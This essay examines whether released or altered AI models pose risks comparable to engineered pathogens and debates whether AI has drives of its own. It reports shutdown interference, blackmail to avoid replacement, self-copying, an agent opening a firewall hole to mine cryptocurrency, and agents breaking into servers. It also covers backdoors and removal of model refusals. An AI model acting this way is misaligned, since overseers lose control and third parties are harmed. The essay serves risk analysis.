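Anthropic says the cases are evidence that researchers connected with "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls, not that a biological threat is imminent. It examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions with such connections and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check these judgements because the company withheld the institutions' names and the details of the work. Anthropic's tests had placed its 2025 models well below the level where they could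 help a skilled user with dangerous research, but it says the evidence no longer allows that assurance for its newer models.

The report also covers six cases involving conventional weapons. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and, within hours of an apparently failed test launch, asked it what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned them, the group had built a simulation toolkit that didn't depend on Claude. Someone in China who was building software to suppress air defences also ran a private model on an internal network, which a ban cannot take away.

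Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is to verify users and limit access to trusted ones. The developer of a released model can't do this once the weights are public. Anthropic also reports that models trained on Claude's replies do not inherit its safeguards and can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the replies contain little about either. The company has a commercial reason to stress this, since it competes with the laboratories it accuses of copying.

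### Comparing the model itself with a pathogen

An altered model that spread by itself would be more like a disease than a bomb. The table compares altered models with diseases at each stage.

| Stage | Engineered pathogen | Hostile altered model | Where the analogy breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would want it | Apocalyptic groups, some states, individuals who want to kill many people | The same people, plus thieves, spies and people who want to free AI | A model can make money for its user without killing anyone |
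| Skill | Practical laboratory skill | Very little to remove refusals; unknown for installing a lasting aim | Anyone can download a finished altered model, but nobody can download practised hands |
| Materials | A laboratory and supplies to make it, but only people to infect afterwards | A powerful enough computer for every copy | Almost anyone can catch a disease, but few computers can run a large model |
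| Ability to spread | Passes from person to person without help | Has to rent or break into each new machine | An agent can choose its targets and change its method |
| Speed | Usually days between one infection and the next | 30 to 60 minutes per copy on undefended test machines | Moving a large file takes time and may attract attention |
| Recall | Impossible | Impossible for files, possible for running copies that someone can find | People can switch off a computer, but not an infected person |
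| Attribution | Difficult if the disease also occurs naturally | Weights may identify the original model, but not who altered it | A captured copy may contain its instructions in plain language |
| Defences | Immunity, vaccines, quarantine | Patches, disconnection, other AI systems | A patch costs almost nothing to copy, while every dose of vaccine needs manufacturing |

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that many groups might want to unleash AI agents. The motives they list are attachment to AI, the belief that it should succeed humanity, accelerationism, which opposes restrictions on AI, and resentment among people who lose their jobs to automation. They also note that about 3% of people are sociopaths or psychopaths. These examples probably overstate how many people would release a hostile agent. Very few sociopaths attempt mass murder, and someone who believes that AI will eventually replace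 people does not necessarily want to release a hostile agent now. But the range of motives is wider than for a pathogen, since a person could free an AI system without wishing anyone harm.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they organised the AI's work rather than for their technical skill. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, who may not be typical. In biology, however, the laboratory trial suggests that practical skill still matters a great deal.

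The two risks differ most clearly in the materials needed to make copies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that biological agents, unlike other weapons of mass destruction, replicate themselves, so a small release can become a worldwide disaster. A virus copies itself using material in the cells it infects, and a city contains millions of potential hosts. Each copy of an altered model needs a suitable computer, and few people own the hardware that the strongest models require.

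A hostile model could spread faster than a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues note that 100 days after scientists detected and sequenced the omicron variant of COVID-19, it had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe. If Palisade's agents could keep up their test speed against real defences, they would spread to every suitable computer long before a disease could infect everyone susceptible to it.

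Immunity also works differently. If each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, an epidemic shrinks once more than two-thirds of people are immune:

$$R = R_0(1-v), \qquad R<1 \ \text{ when }\ v > 1-\frac{1}{R_0}$$

An outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population exceeds $1 - 1/R_0$, where $R_0$ is the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. With $R_0 = 3$, that threshold is about 67%. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI agent spreading between computers if it tried machines at random and always used the same flaw. But an agent can look for unpatched machines, or try another flaw when a patch blocks the first, so patching two-thirds of computers might not be enough to stop it from spreading.

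Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if they had, to rewrite the malware until it went undetected. People had designed this process around a hosted model, and no copy of the model was spreading by itself. The case still shows that AI can change an attack to get past a defence, whereas a virus adapts only through mutation and selection.

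Software attacks cost less to defend against than engineered pathogens. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites estimates that developing a new virus might cost about $100,000 and creating a vaccine against it over $1 billion, a ratio of 1 to 10,000. The virus figure excludes the cost of failed attempts. Nothing suggests a similar gap for software. A company can write one patch and send it to every customer in a day, and it can use AI to find its own flaws first. The weak point is that some owners install patches late or never, which leaves them exposed to attackers who study a published patch to learn what it repairs.

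### Which danger is greater

Hendrycks and colleagues list both bioterrorism and deliberately unleashed AI agents under malicious use, and do not say which is worse. They treat rogue AIs, which humans lose control of because the systems' own goals are faulty, as a separate category. This separation makes sense because a person who gives an agent a murderous goal is responsible for the harm in the same way as a person who releases a virus. Their example of an unleashed agent was ChaosGPT, and agents have since overcome many of its weaknesses.

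Others, such as Hoscilowicz and the expert quoted in Live Science, expect people misusing AI to be a bigger problem than AI acting alone. Most of what companies have reported fits this view. In the cyber operations that Anthropic disrupted, AI did much of the work, but people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

Kapoor and colleagues' approach doesn't rank the two risks by itself, but it identifies the baselines a ranking would need. For biology, the baseline is what a would-be attacker could do with textbooks, search engines and hosted models. For an unleashed agent, it is existing computer worms and human criminals who direct AI themselves. A self-copying model that only stole passwords might add little to the malware already in circulation.

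How often attacks happen also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that altered models led to one pathogen attack a century and that it killed 10 million people, an average of 100,000 deaths a year. If people released 1,000 hostile agents a year, each would have to kill 100 people on average to do as much damage. Agents are probably much easier to release than pathogens, but most of them seem unlikely to kill anybody.

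Help with pathogens would rank higher as a risk if models could guide a beginner through the practical work as well as the theory. Once released, a pathogen can keep killing without a computer, an operator, an internet connection or further technical work by its makers. The most useful evidence would be a larger version of the laboratory trial, with current models and better-trained users. If AI raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, for example, the relatively reassuring results of 2025 would no longer apply.

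Unleashed AI agents would pose a risk comparable to that of engineered pathogens if they could survive for weeks against people trying to remove them, obtain computing power faster than they lost it, and keep pursuing a harmful aim without correction. They would also need a way to do serious physical damage, perhaps through power stations or hospitals.

Neither condition has been met in public tests, which is a reason to rank ordinary misuse first for now. That ranking could change quickly because it depends on the limits of particular models.

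The two dangers could also combine. An agent that wanted to kill as many people as possible might well choose a pathogen, just as ChaosGPT chose a nuclear bomb. It would then face the same difficulty as a human terrorist, since somebody would have to do the laboratory work. Some defences would therefore help whichever danger is greater. Companies that sell custom DNA can check what is in each order, whether it comes from a person or an agent. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend monitoring wastewater for new diseases and improving protective equipment, neither of which depends on keeping control of a model's weights.

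## The claim that tool-like AI has no drives

Many scientists and philosophers hold that AI has no drives of its own, and that people who expect machines to seek power or resist shutdown are projecting human wishes onto software. If they are right, an altered model is only as dangerous as the person who altered it. Some defend the claim by appealing to what intelligence is, others to where drives come from, and others to how companies build and use AI, so evidence against one argument may not weaken the others.

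### Intelligence without ambition

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then at Facebook, made a well-known version of this claim in the 2019 *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator". They described intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, which has to come from elsewhere. They argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in primate evolution. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

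The psychologist Steven Pinker had already made much the same argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he wrote, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He returned to it in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), where he compared the fear of a robot uprising to a worry that jet planes will swoop down on cattle because they have surpassed eagles at flying.

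This argument is hard to fault as far as it goes. People who worry about AI even rely on a very similar idea, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments that AI could be catastrophic, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) explain that defenders of the thesis use it to deny that a very intelligent system would come to share human values. By the same reasoning that intelligence doesn't make a system want to dominate, it doesn't make a system kind. A model's goals then depend on its training and instructions. Zador and LeCun didn't suggest that these will always be good, and they expected people to turn AI into weapons.

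### Bred like a domestic animal

A second argument is that drives such as self-preservation come from natural selection, which AI has not gone through. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes two meanings of "goal", saying that evolved creatures have non-negotiable drives that stay the same across contexts, whereas a program has narrow targets that depend on the situation. In an essay for Human Progress about the murderous computer HAL 9000, he gives the example of a chess program, which plays to win but will not resist if someone unplugs it one move before checkmate.

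AI models undergo a kind of selection, because companies develop some further and abandon others. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that this meets the minimal definition of natural selection, which requires only that individuals vary, some variants do better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. They argue that it matters more who does the selecting. In the wild, animals that protect themselves leave more offspring, but dog breeders often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, which produced meek and obedient ones.

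Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI meets this criterion, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. But they warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because the result depends on what the breeder wants. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also make an exception for AI that "goes feral" and copies itself without human supervision, since it might then truly evolve.

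Their comparison explains well why companies tend to produce obliging assistants. It is a weaker reason to think that a language model contains nothing resembling a survival instinct, because the model learned from text written by creatures that did evolve. Panickssery and colleagues strengthened answers in favour of survival by adding a pattern already present in Llama 2 before its assistant training. Boudry concedes that nothing human is entirely alien to these models, however hard developers try to train it out.

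### Services and tools

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about future technology, objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he writes that studies of superintelligence have typically imagined an agent that scores every possible outcome and chooses the best. He thinks AI is more likely to develop as a collection of services, each doing a particular kind of work. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he adds that one system may use dozens of specialised models for a brief task, with no lasting entity behind them. Developers optimise their models to give useful results, not to ensure an individual system's survival.

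The coding assistant fits this description. It has no continuous self to protect, because each repair starts a new run from the same weights, and no memory carries over from the last run unless the firm saves notes.

But a harmful tendency can persist without a lasting self, either in the weights or in text that each run passes to the next, as happened with Palisade's agents. Drexler's account suggests that a drive is less likely to develop by accident, but it doesn't rule out somebody installing one.

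Holden Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents in 2012. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. He suggested that people could build very powerful AI the same way, to offer plans without carrying them out.

Developers could do this, but they have commercial reasons not to. Bales and colleagues cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that systems that pursue goals are better at complicated tasks, so developers may build them deliberately, or training may produce them unintentionally. Coding agents are now ordinary commercial products. Whether an AI system is a tool also depends on the program around it, as Auto-GPT showed, and the owner of a released model can change that program in an afternoon.

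### The coffee robot

The main argument against this claim is instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro set out in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. They argued that an agent with almost any goal, even one without built-in instincts, has reason to stay switched on, gain resources and stop others from changing its goal, because these things help it succeed.

The best-known example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's robot that fetches coffee. The robot is rewarded only for delivering the coffee. A person nearby might switch it off before it does, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell defended the example in a 2019 online argument with LeCun, Zador and others, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

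Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and the robot will certainly succeed unless the person switches it off, which has probability $p$. The robot's expected reward is $1-p$ if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. The robot needs no hatred or fear of death to reach this result, which Russell considered a simple mathematical observation.

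Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021. Its basic idea appears in a small example. An agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among $n$ others. If its goal assigns each outcome a random value from the same range, the chance that shutdown is the best is

$$P(\text{shutdown is best}) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

If there are three outcomes besides shutdown, shutdown is best for one goal in four, and if there are 99, it is best for one in a hundred. Turner's theorem shows more generally that in many environments where staying on leaves more options open, staying on is the best policy for most goals.

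The theorem is about perfect agents and a very wide range of goals, but real models are imperfect and developers do not choose goals at random. Bales and colleagues report the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, which human intentions and training data will constrain. Even if most conceivable goals would give a system reason to preserve itself, the ones that companies train for might not. Other critics have challenged parts of the thesis. Peter Salib, for example, doubts that an AI system would want to improve itself, since it might not be able to control what its improved successor wanted.

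### LeCun's brakes

LeCun did not dispute Russell's arithmetic, but replied that the robot loses its reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared it to building a car without brakes. He also thought that instrumental sub-goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. Zador added that attacking people would be risky for the robot, since they might retaliate.

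Suppose the designer adds a safeguard to the example, a penalty $c$ for pressing the button. The robot now expects $1-c$ if it presses and $1-p$ if it doesn't, so it will press only when $c$ is smaller than $p$. If there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off, a penalty worth 2% of a coffee is enough to stop it from pressing. LeCun is right that a designer can easily remove this particular incentive.

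The penalty covers only what the designer thought of. If the robot can instead lock the kitchen door, which carries no penalty, it can expect the full reward again. Richard Mallah, another participant in the debate, said there are too many such exceptions to list. Boudry suggests a broader rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero. But developers train language models by rewarding the behaviour they observe. If they catch a fraction $q$ of the resistance, the expected reward for resisting is $1-q$, which is still higher than that for not resisting whenever $q$ is less than $p$.

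Even competent designers can get an objective wrong. Bales and colleagues describe a system whose developers rewarded it for scoring points in a boat-racing game, hoping it would learn to win races. Instead, it learned to steer in circles and collect points. Another system learned to pick up shields while gathering apples among monsters. When researchers moved it to a place without monsters, it kept collecting shields, which now only wasted time. A drive might arise by accident in roughly this way, when a tendency that was useful in training continues after its purpose is gone.

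LeCun cited Facebook's decision several years earlier to stop maximising clicks as an example of people correcting a bad objective. Russell took the same change as proof that a capable company had chosen the wrong objective for a powerful system. Both have a point, but Facebook could make the correction because it controlled the only copy of the system.

### Shutdown and blackmail

In 2019 the two sides were arguing about hypothetical robots, but researchers have since tested real models that nobody had altered to make them hostile. In 2025, Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials in which it gave thirteen models simple problems to solve on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown program so that they could complete the work, in up to 97% of trials under some conditions. Some did so even when their instructions told them to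 allow the shutdown.

The 97% is the highest rate for any condition, not an average, and the rates varied greatly with the wording of the instructions. The experiment still contradicts Boudry's statement that today's language models are completely indifferent to interruption. These agents were not indifferent to it in the middle of a task, though a chatbot between questions may be. The result also slightly weakens LeCun's reply, because some models did not follow an instruction to permit shutdown, which is a crude safeguard.

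In Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, also from 2025, Claude handled email at an invented company and found messages showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of the runs of one version, and that several leading models from other companies did so in about 80% or more.

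Boudry points out that every detail of the story led towards blackmail. The messages described the replacement as a kind of death, and sympathetic colleagues wrote as if a friend were about to be executed. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of another case. The AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned it would be replaced. According to the magazine, transcripts from Apollo Research, which ran the test, show that the researchers told the model to advance renewable energy at all costs, said that nothing else mattered, and then gave it a company email explaining how it might copy itself.

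These instructions are good evidence against a spontaneous wish to live, but much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which predicts that a system with a long-term goal will protect itself to achieve it. Hinton gave the magazine this argument when asked whether Claude had a survival instinct. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't behave this way. Someone asked to fetch a coffee does not first gather all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop them.

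Some incidents happened outside invented stories. *Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, describes one that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025. One of their AI agents had connected to an outside address, in effect opening a hole in the company's firewall, and had used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero treats this as a case of a model acting as though it had goals of its own. Gaining resources is one of the sub-goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, though a single incident can't show why the agent did it.

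The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved far more agents. The writer Venkatesh Rao notes that roughly 700 eventually took part. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on 898 hacking puzzles, according to *Models Don't Go Rogue*, and the unreleased model accounted for about 95% of the agents. METR, which investigated, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The case resembles the coffee robot more than HAL, because the agents did something nobody wanted while working on a task they had been given.

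### Role-play or a drive?

Boudry reads the blackmail results as role-play, in which a language model continues whatever story it is in. He quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it would write romance in a romantic novel. The model can draw on many stories about machines that fight back, which chorrocks notes in *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive* range from the 1920 play *R.U.R.* to HAL. Palisade's finding that small changes of wording made a large difference also fits this reading, since a settled drive should depend less on phrasing.

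One of Anthropic's results fits less well with the idea that the model was playing along with a fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it stated that it thought the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. If it had been playing along, it should probably have blackmailed more often when it said it was in a test. But these statements may themselves be part of the fiction, because a character who is about to commit blackmail seldom says that the situation isn't real.

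The Hugging Face agents also wrote in a theatrical style. One responded to finding a shared message board with "OH MY GOD!" Rao says such language shows that the agent represented the discovery in the terms people use for excitement, but doesn't prove that it felt excitement. The agents broke into real servers whether or not they felt anything.

For this reason, some people think the distinction hardly matters in practice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that it makes no difference whether the behaviour comes from an odd kind of play-acting or from self-awareness. Mitchell rejects the idea that models want to survive, but she told Quanta Magazine that a model with access to somebody's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role. Boudry also thinks that today's agents are too unpredictable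 to have free access to people's email and money.

The two readings lead to different predictions. If the behaviour is a response to a particular story, developers should be able to reduce it by changing the prompt. If it comes from a drive, it should also appear in unrelated work, but the public tests have mostly put models in situations designed to provoke it.

Both readings may also be partly right. In Anthropic's persona selection model, the assistant is a persona whose traits largely determine how it behaves. A model that plays the same persona in every conversation will show that persona's habits each time. If those habits include avoiding shutdown, the tendency could count as a drive even though it began as part of a role.

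Philosophers disagree about what explains such behaviour. Dung and Thormann (2026) use "inflationists" for those who think mental states play a key part in it. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, says that a system would care about its survival only if it had to keep itself in existence, as a living cell does, and could fail. A chatbot's output does not affect whether its own structure survives. Di Paolo may well be right about caring, but a program could disable a shutdown command without caring about anything.

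Writers also disagree about the vocabulary. Ahmed (2026), in *Going rogue*, asks whether we should stop describing faulty models as if they were people. *Models Don't Go Rogue* blames OpenAI for inadequate safeguards, and critics of human-like language often complain that it lets companies escape responsibility. The software engineer Sean Goedecke replies that it doesn't have to. If a group of overenthusiastic interns had broken into Hugging Face, he says, we could hold OpenAI responsible without denying that the interns were people.

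### What released models would need

Each version of the claim would make released models safe only under certain conditions. If intelligence supplies no goals, then everyone who gives a model its goals would have to choose harmless ones or lack the skill to make it pursue harmful ones. Pinker thought in 2015 that a malevolent person would need technical brilliance and a team of loyal conspirators to release destructive robots. This would be reassuring now only if changing a published model were about as hard as building those robots.

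The comparison with domestic animals holds only if good breeders control reproduction. A company can do this for its own models, but anyone who downloads the weights can train and distribute new versions. The comparison would then hold only if those people also wanted obedient models and no version could copy itself for long without supervision.

Drexler's argument would be enough only if tasks remained short and separate and the weights had no tendency that reappeared in each task. Karnofsky's kind of tool would not act on its own plans as long as nobody connected it to a program that carried them out.

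LeCun's position depends on the most demanding condition. He expected people to control AI more easily than they control one another, because they can directly change a machine's objective and correct it when something goes wrong. With a released model, that control belongs to whoever holds the copy. For his position to hold, either the safeguards would have to stay in place in every copy that matters, or the people responsible for those copies would have to notice a fault and want to repair it.

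## Whether hostile modification undermines the no-drives claim

Someone can accept that AI systems want nothing when they leave the developer and still think that publishing them is dangerous. The argument has five premises:

1. Anyone can alter a released model.
2. An alteration can install something that works like a drive.
3. The altered model stays capable.
4. Somebody will want to make such a model.
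5. The model can do great harm despite the people and systems that defend against it.

If all five are true, releasing a model is not safe just because it has no drives at the time. Orangutans and dog breeding are irrelevant here, because the argument does not depend on AI developing ambitions by itself.

If each of the five premises could well be true, a lack of drives does not guarantee safety. Showing that a release will probably end in disaster takes more support, because the premises must be probable together. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%.

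### Bengio's version

Bengio reached a similar conclusion in 2023 from two hypotheses. The first is that brains are biological machines, so a machine could in principle be as intelligent as a person. The second is that a computer that learned as well as a person would overtake people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and take in information much faster. He inferred that people could one day build a superintelligent AI that pursues its own goals. He called such a system "potentially rogue" unless its goals reliably included the well-being of humanity. The term covers any autonomous AI that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity.

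He then considered the objection that people may never build a rogue AI even if they can. He answered that the quickest route to one is for someone to make it on purpose and give it the explicit goal of destroying humanity or part of it. Some people have always wanted to kill on a large scale. They have done limited damage because they are rare and usually lack the means, which a public recipe for a rogue AI would give them. A nuclear bomb takes a huge amount of money and expertise to build, and it destroys one city or region. Someone could give an AI that understood language its goal by typing a sentence, even if the AI understood the sentence imperfectly.

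This part of the essay doesn't conflict with what LeCun or Pinker said about where drives come from, since the murderous purpose comes from a human. But it is about superintelligent systems, which Bengio said did not yet exist. Applied to models people can download today, the argument no longer depends on his two hypotheses, but it is much harder to show that a modified model could do catastrophic harm.

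Another version of the argument doesn't require a malicious person either. A goal can be thought of as a ranking of possible states of the world, and two parties with different rankings may end up in conflict even if neither wants power. Suppose a thief tells an agent to keep a website for stolen bank cards online, and the police want it offline. The agent gains nothing from defeating the police as such, but it can't do its job otherwise. It would therefore conflict with the police even if LeCun is right that machines have no instinct to dominate.

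Who wins such a conflict depends on more than intelligence. The police have legal powers, money and the cooperation of the company that owns the server, while the agent has speed and perhaps some spare copies. The argument also assumes that the agent ranks outcomes consistently, but models that researchers have made hostile by fine-tuning are often too erratic to do so.

### Altering a model without ruining it

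The premise that anyone can alter a released model is close to settled for refusals, because a free tool removes them in minutes. It also holds for instructions, because anyone can type new ones.

There is much less evidence that modification can install a drive. Further training and steering change what models write about shutdown and power, but researchers have hardly tested whether a model would act on an installed aim. An attacker may not need a drive in the weights, though, since Palisade's agents carried their goal from machine to machine as a paragraph of text.

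Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on AI and evolution, that a desire for self-preservation or dominance doesn't arise automatically as a system gets smarter. In his view, somebody has to program it in, or blind selection has to produce it over thousands of generations. He means this to be reassuring about the models that companies sell, but a hostile person would try to program in such a desire directly.

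He could appeal to his distinction between an animal's drives, which stay the same in every context, and a program's narrow targets. An instruction to stay online is a narrow target. But if a scaffold gives the model that instruction at every step for three weeks, the people trying to shut the agent down will have much the same trouble as they would with a real drive. The distinction matters more once they have a copy of the agent, because deleting an instruction is much easier than finding and removing a tendency in the weights.

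Hostile training and strong steering often make the altered model less capable, while abliteration usually does less damage and an instruction does none. The most practical choice for an attacker today is therefore probably an abliterated model with a hostile standing instruction. This combination satisfies the premises about drives and capability reasonably well, as long as "works like a drive" means only that the behaviour lasts while the instruction is present.

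### Who would want it

Bengio suggested that people who want destruction might be moved by anger at injustice, racism, conspiracy theories or religious cults, or might be sociopaths or people in psychotic episodes. People who think AI should succeed humanity, or who want to free it from restrictions, may not wish anybody harm. Criminals want money, and curious people might start a destructive agent to see what it does. A person can type "destroy humanity" into a program without hating humanity, and the user who set up ChaosGPT may have been curious.

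Most attackers, however, would rather have an obedient tool. A thief wants to keep the money he steals, and an agent that values its own survival might spend it on servers. A terrorist usually has a particular enemy in mind. An intelligence service needs to be able to call off an operation. An abliterated model that follows instructions is cheaper, more predictable and already available, so probably far fewer people want a model with its own aims than want to misuse an obedient one.

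The objection is good, but it doesn't cover everybody. Some people want a result that nobody can stop, including themselves. A criminal may also want an agent that obeys him and resists everyone else, for the same reason malware writers make their programs hard to remove. It makes no practical difference to a hospital with that agent on its servers that the agent obeys a man in another country. If the police arrest him, the agent may carry on with its last instructions.

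When a great many people could do something, even a very rare motive matters. Suppose that $N$ = 100,000 people are able to build a hostile agent and release it, and that each has an independent chance $p$ of one in 100,000 of doing it. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-p)^N = 1-(1-0.00001)^{100{,}000} \approx 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63$$

The average number of builders is one, with a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. If a million people had the ability, there would almost certainly be at least one builder.

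Both inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real values. The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that each person's chance of success is independent of everyone else's. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a simple recipe for such an agent exists. If it exists, each person has a one in 10,000 chance of using it, and otherwise nobody succeeds. Each person's overall chance is still one in 100,000, but the chance that anyone builds the agent falls from 63% to about 10%. Adding more people does not remove the doubt about whether such an agent can be built at all, because that doubt applies to everyone at once.

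### Whether defenders would win

A builder also has to succeed. If only one hostile agent in a hundred survived long enough to do serious harm, the 63% in the example would fall to about 1%. ChaosGPT, for example, failed badly.

This objection weakens as models improve, and an attacker who fails can try again. Once someone finds a method that works, they can publish it, and others then need less skill to use it. This happened with abliteration, where the number of newly altered models almost quadrupled after someone automated the work.

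A second reply is that well-behaved AI will outnumber the hostile kind. Boudry expects that "docile, well-aligned AIs" will "hunt down the baddies". He points to computer viruses, some of which rewrite their own code to avoid detection. Hackers and defenders have been adapting to each other for decades without, he says, any truly catastrophic outcome. He thinks feral AI could threaten human existence only if one system improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, and he finds this implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He concedes that people hunted several large species to extinction in the Ice Age, but argues that humans, unlike those animals, would have domesticated AI to defend them.

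But a threat can kill millions of people, as COVID-19 did, without coming close to causing extinction. Parasites are also a doubtful guide to weapons. Natural selection tends to disfavor parasites that kill their hosts too quickly, because they have fewer chances to spread, whereas an attacker can choose a goal that destroys the agent along with its targets.

The number of friendly AI systems matters less than what they can protect. Suppose a hostile agent attacks 500 hospitals and each has a 99% chance of keeping it out. The agent will get into five on average and has a 99.3% chance of getting into at least one. But if a national disaster would require 50 hospitals to fail at once, the chance of one is practically zero as long as the hospitals fail independently. If all 500 run the same program and the agent finds a flaw in it, they may all fail together. Friendly AI helps most if it finds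 that flaw first and the hospitals install the fix.

Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, wants defensive AI of this sort to become a third part of American policy, alongside restrictions on chip exports and efforts to persuade developers to build safe models. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the effect of a release depends on the society that receives it, including its existing weaknesses and defences. So the same model might do far less harm in a country that promptly patches its hospitals' software than in one that doesn't.

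The best hosted models are some months ahead of the best released ones, which currently gives defenders one clear advantage. Defenders can use it only if the hosted models will help them, and those models did not help Hugging Face. Attackers' tools are improving too. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, AI can replace skilled attackers and can find and exploit flaws faster and on a larger scale than teams of human experts.

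Decades of malware are reasonable evidence that defenders can keep up with programs that people write, but weaker evidence that they can keep up with agents that choose their own next step, so neither side can prove its case from this history. The premise that harm would reach the scale Bengio had in mind remains the least supported of the five, but serious damage to some hospitals or companies requires no new assumptions.

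### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026 PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a debate about whether hostile traits in AI would come from people or from evolution. It began on 20 April with *Evolvable AI*, by the Hungarian biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels. They call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls.

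They argue that evolution tends to produce selfish actors, and that these can be dangerous without being clever. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. AI could also evolve faster than animals, because a system could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design instead of relying on chance mutations.

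Boudry and Friederich had argued a year earlier that companies breed AI to be docile, much as people bred dogs. Müller and colleagues replied that animal breeders selected for traits like fur and milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could erode their control. Boudry answered this in his essay (a version dated 19 May appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026) and later in a shorter commentary in PNAS. He pointed out that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control.

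The chess example supports his view that skill does not produce ambition. It is weaker evidence about control, because skill at chess would not help a program escape from a computer. An agent that writes and tests software learns much of what it would need to escape.

Müller and colleagues' objection about released models is the most relevant to hostile modification. In passages Boudry quotes, they say that open weights make models easy to copy and modify, and that many people shape which versions spread. Even if the developer selects for docility, a platform may then select for engagement and an adversary for "offensive capability". They think this resembles ecology more than husbandry.

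Boudry replied that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced medieval crops and dog breeds without central direction. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. If a criminal selects a model for its skill at attacking computers, the harm comes from what the criminal wants, and calling the model selfish would explain nothing. In the same way, the harm of an especially addictive cigarette comes from a tobacco company's wish for profit.

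A modified model's purpose does come from the person who modified it, and this is a good defence of the view that AI has no drives of its own. But it doesn't answer somebody who is worried about released models because criminals can modify them. Having many different people modify the models doesn't help much either if one of them is enough to cause a disaster.

Müller and colleagues also said that hidden triggers persist "under ordinary safety regimes". Boudry complained that they gave no reference, and replied that apparent deception in language models comes mostly from their ability to continue a story. The claim about triggers closely fits a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors survived safety training. Storytelling does not explain those results, but the researchers had planted the backdoors, so the experiment is not evidence that deception evolves by itself.

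### "Wuhan moment"

The original paper asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry called this overblown. He wrote that the coronavirus came from a lineage that selection in bats and other animals had made more infectious over hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been under human control.

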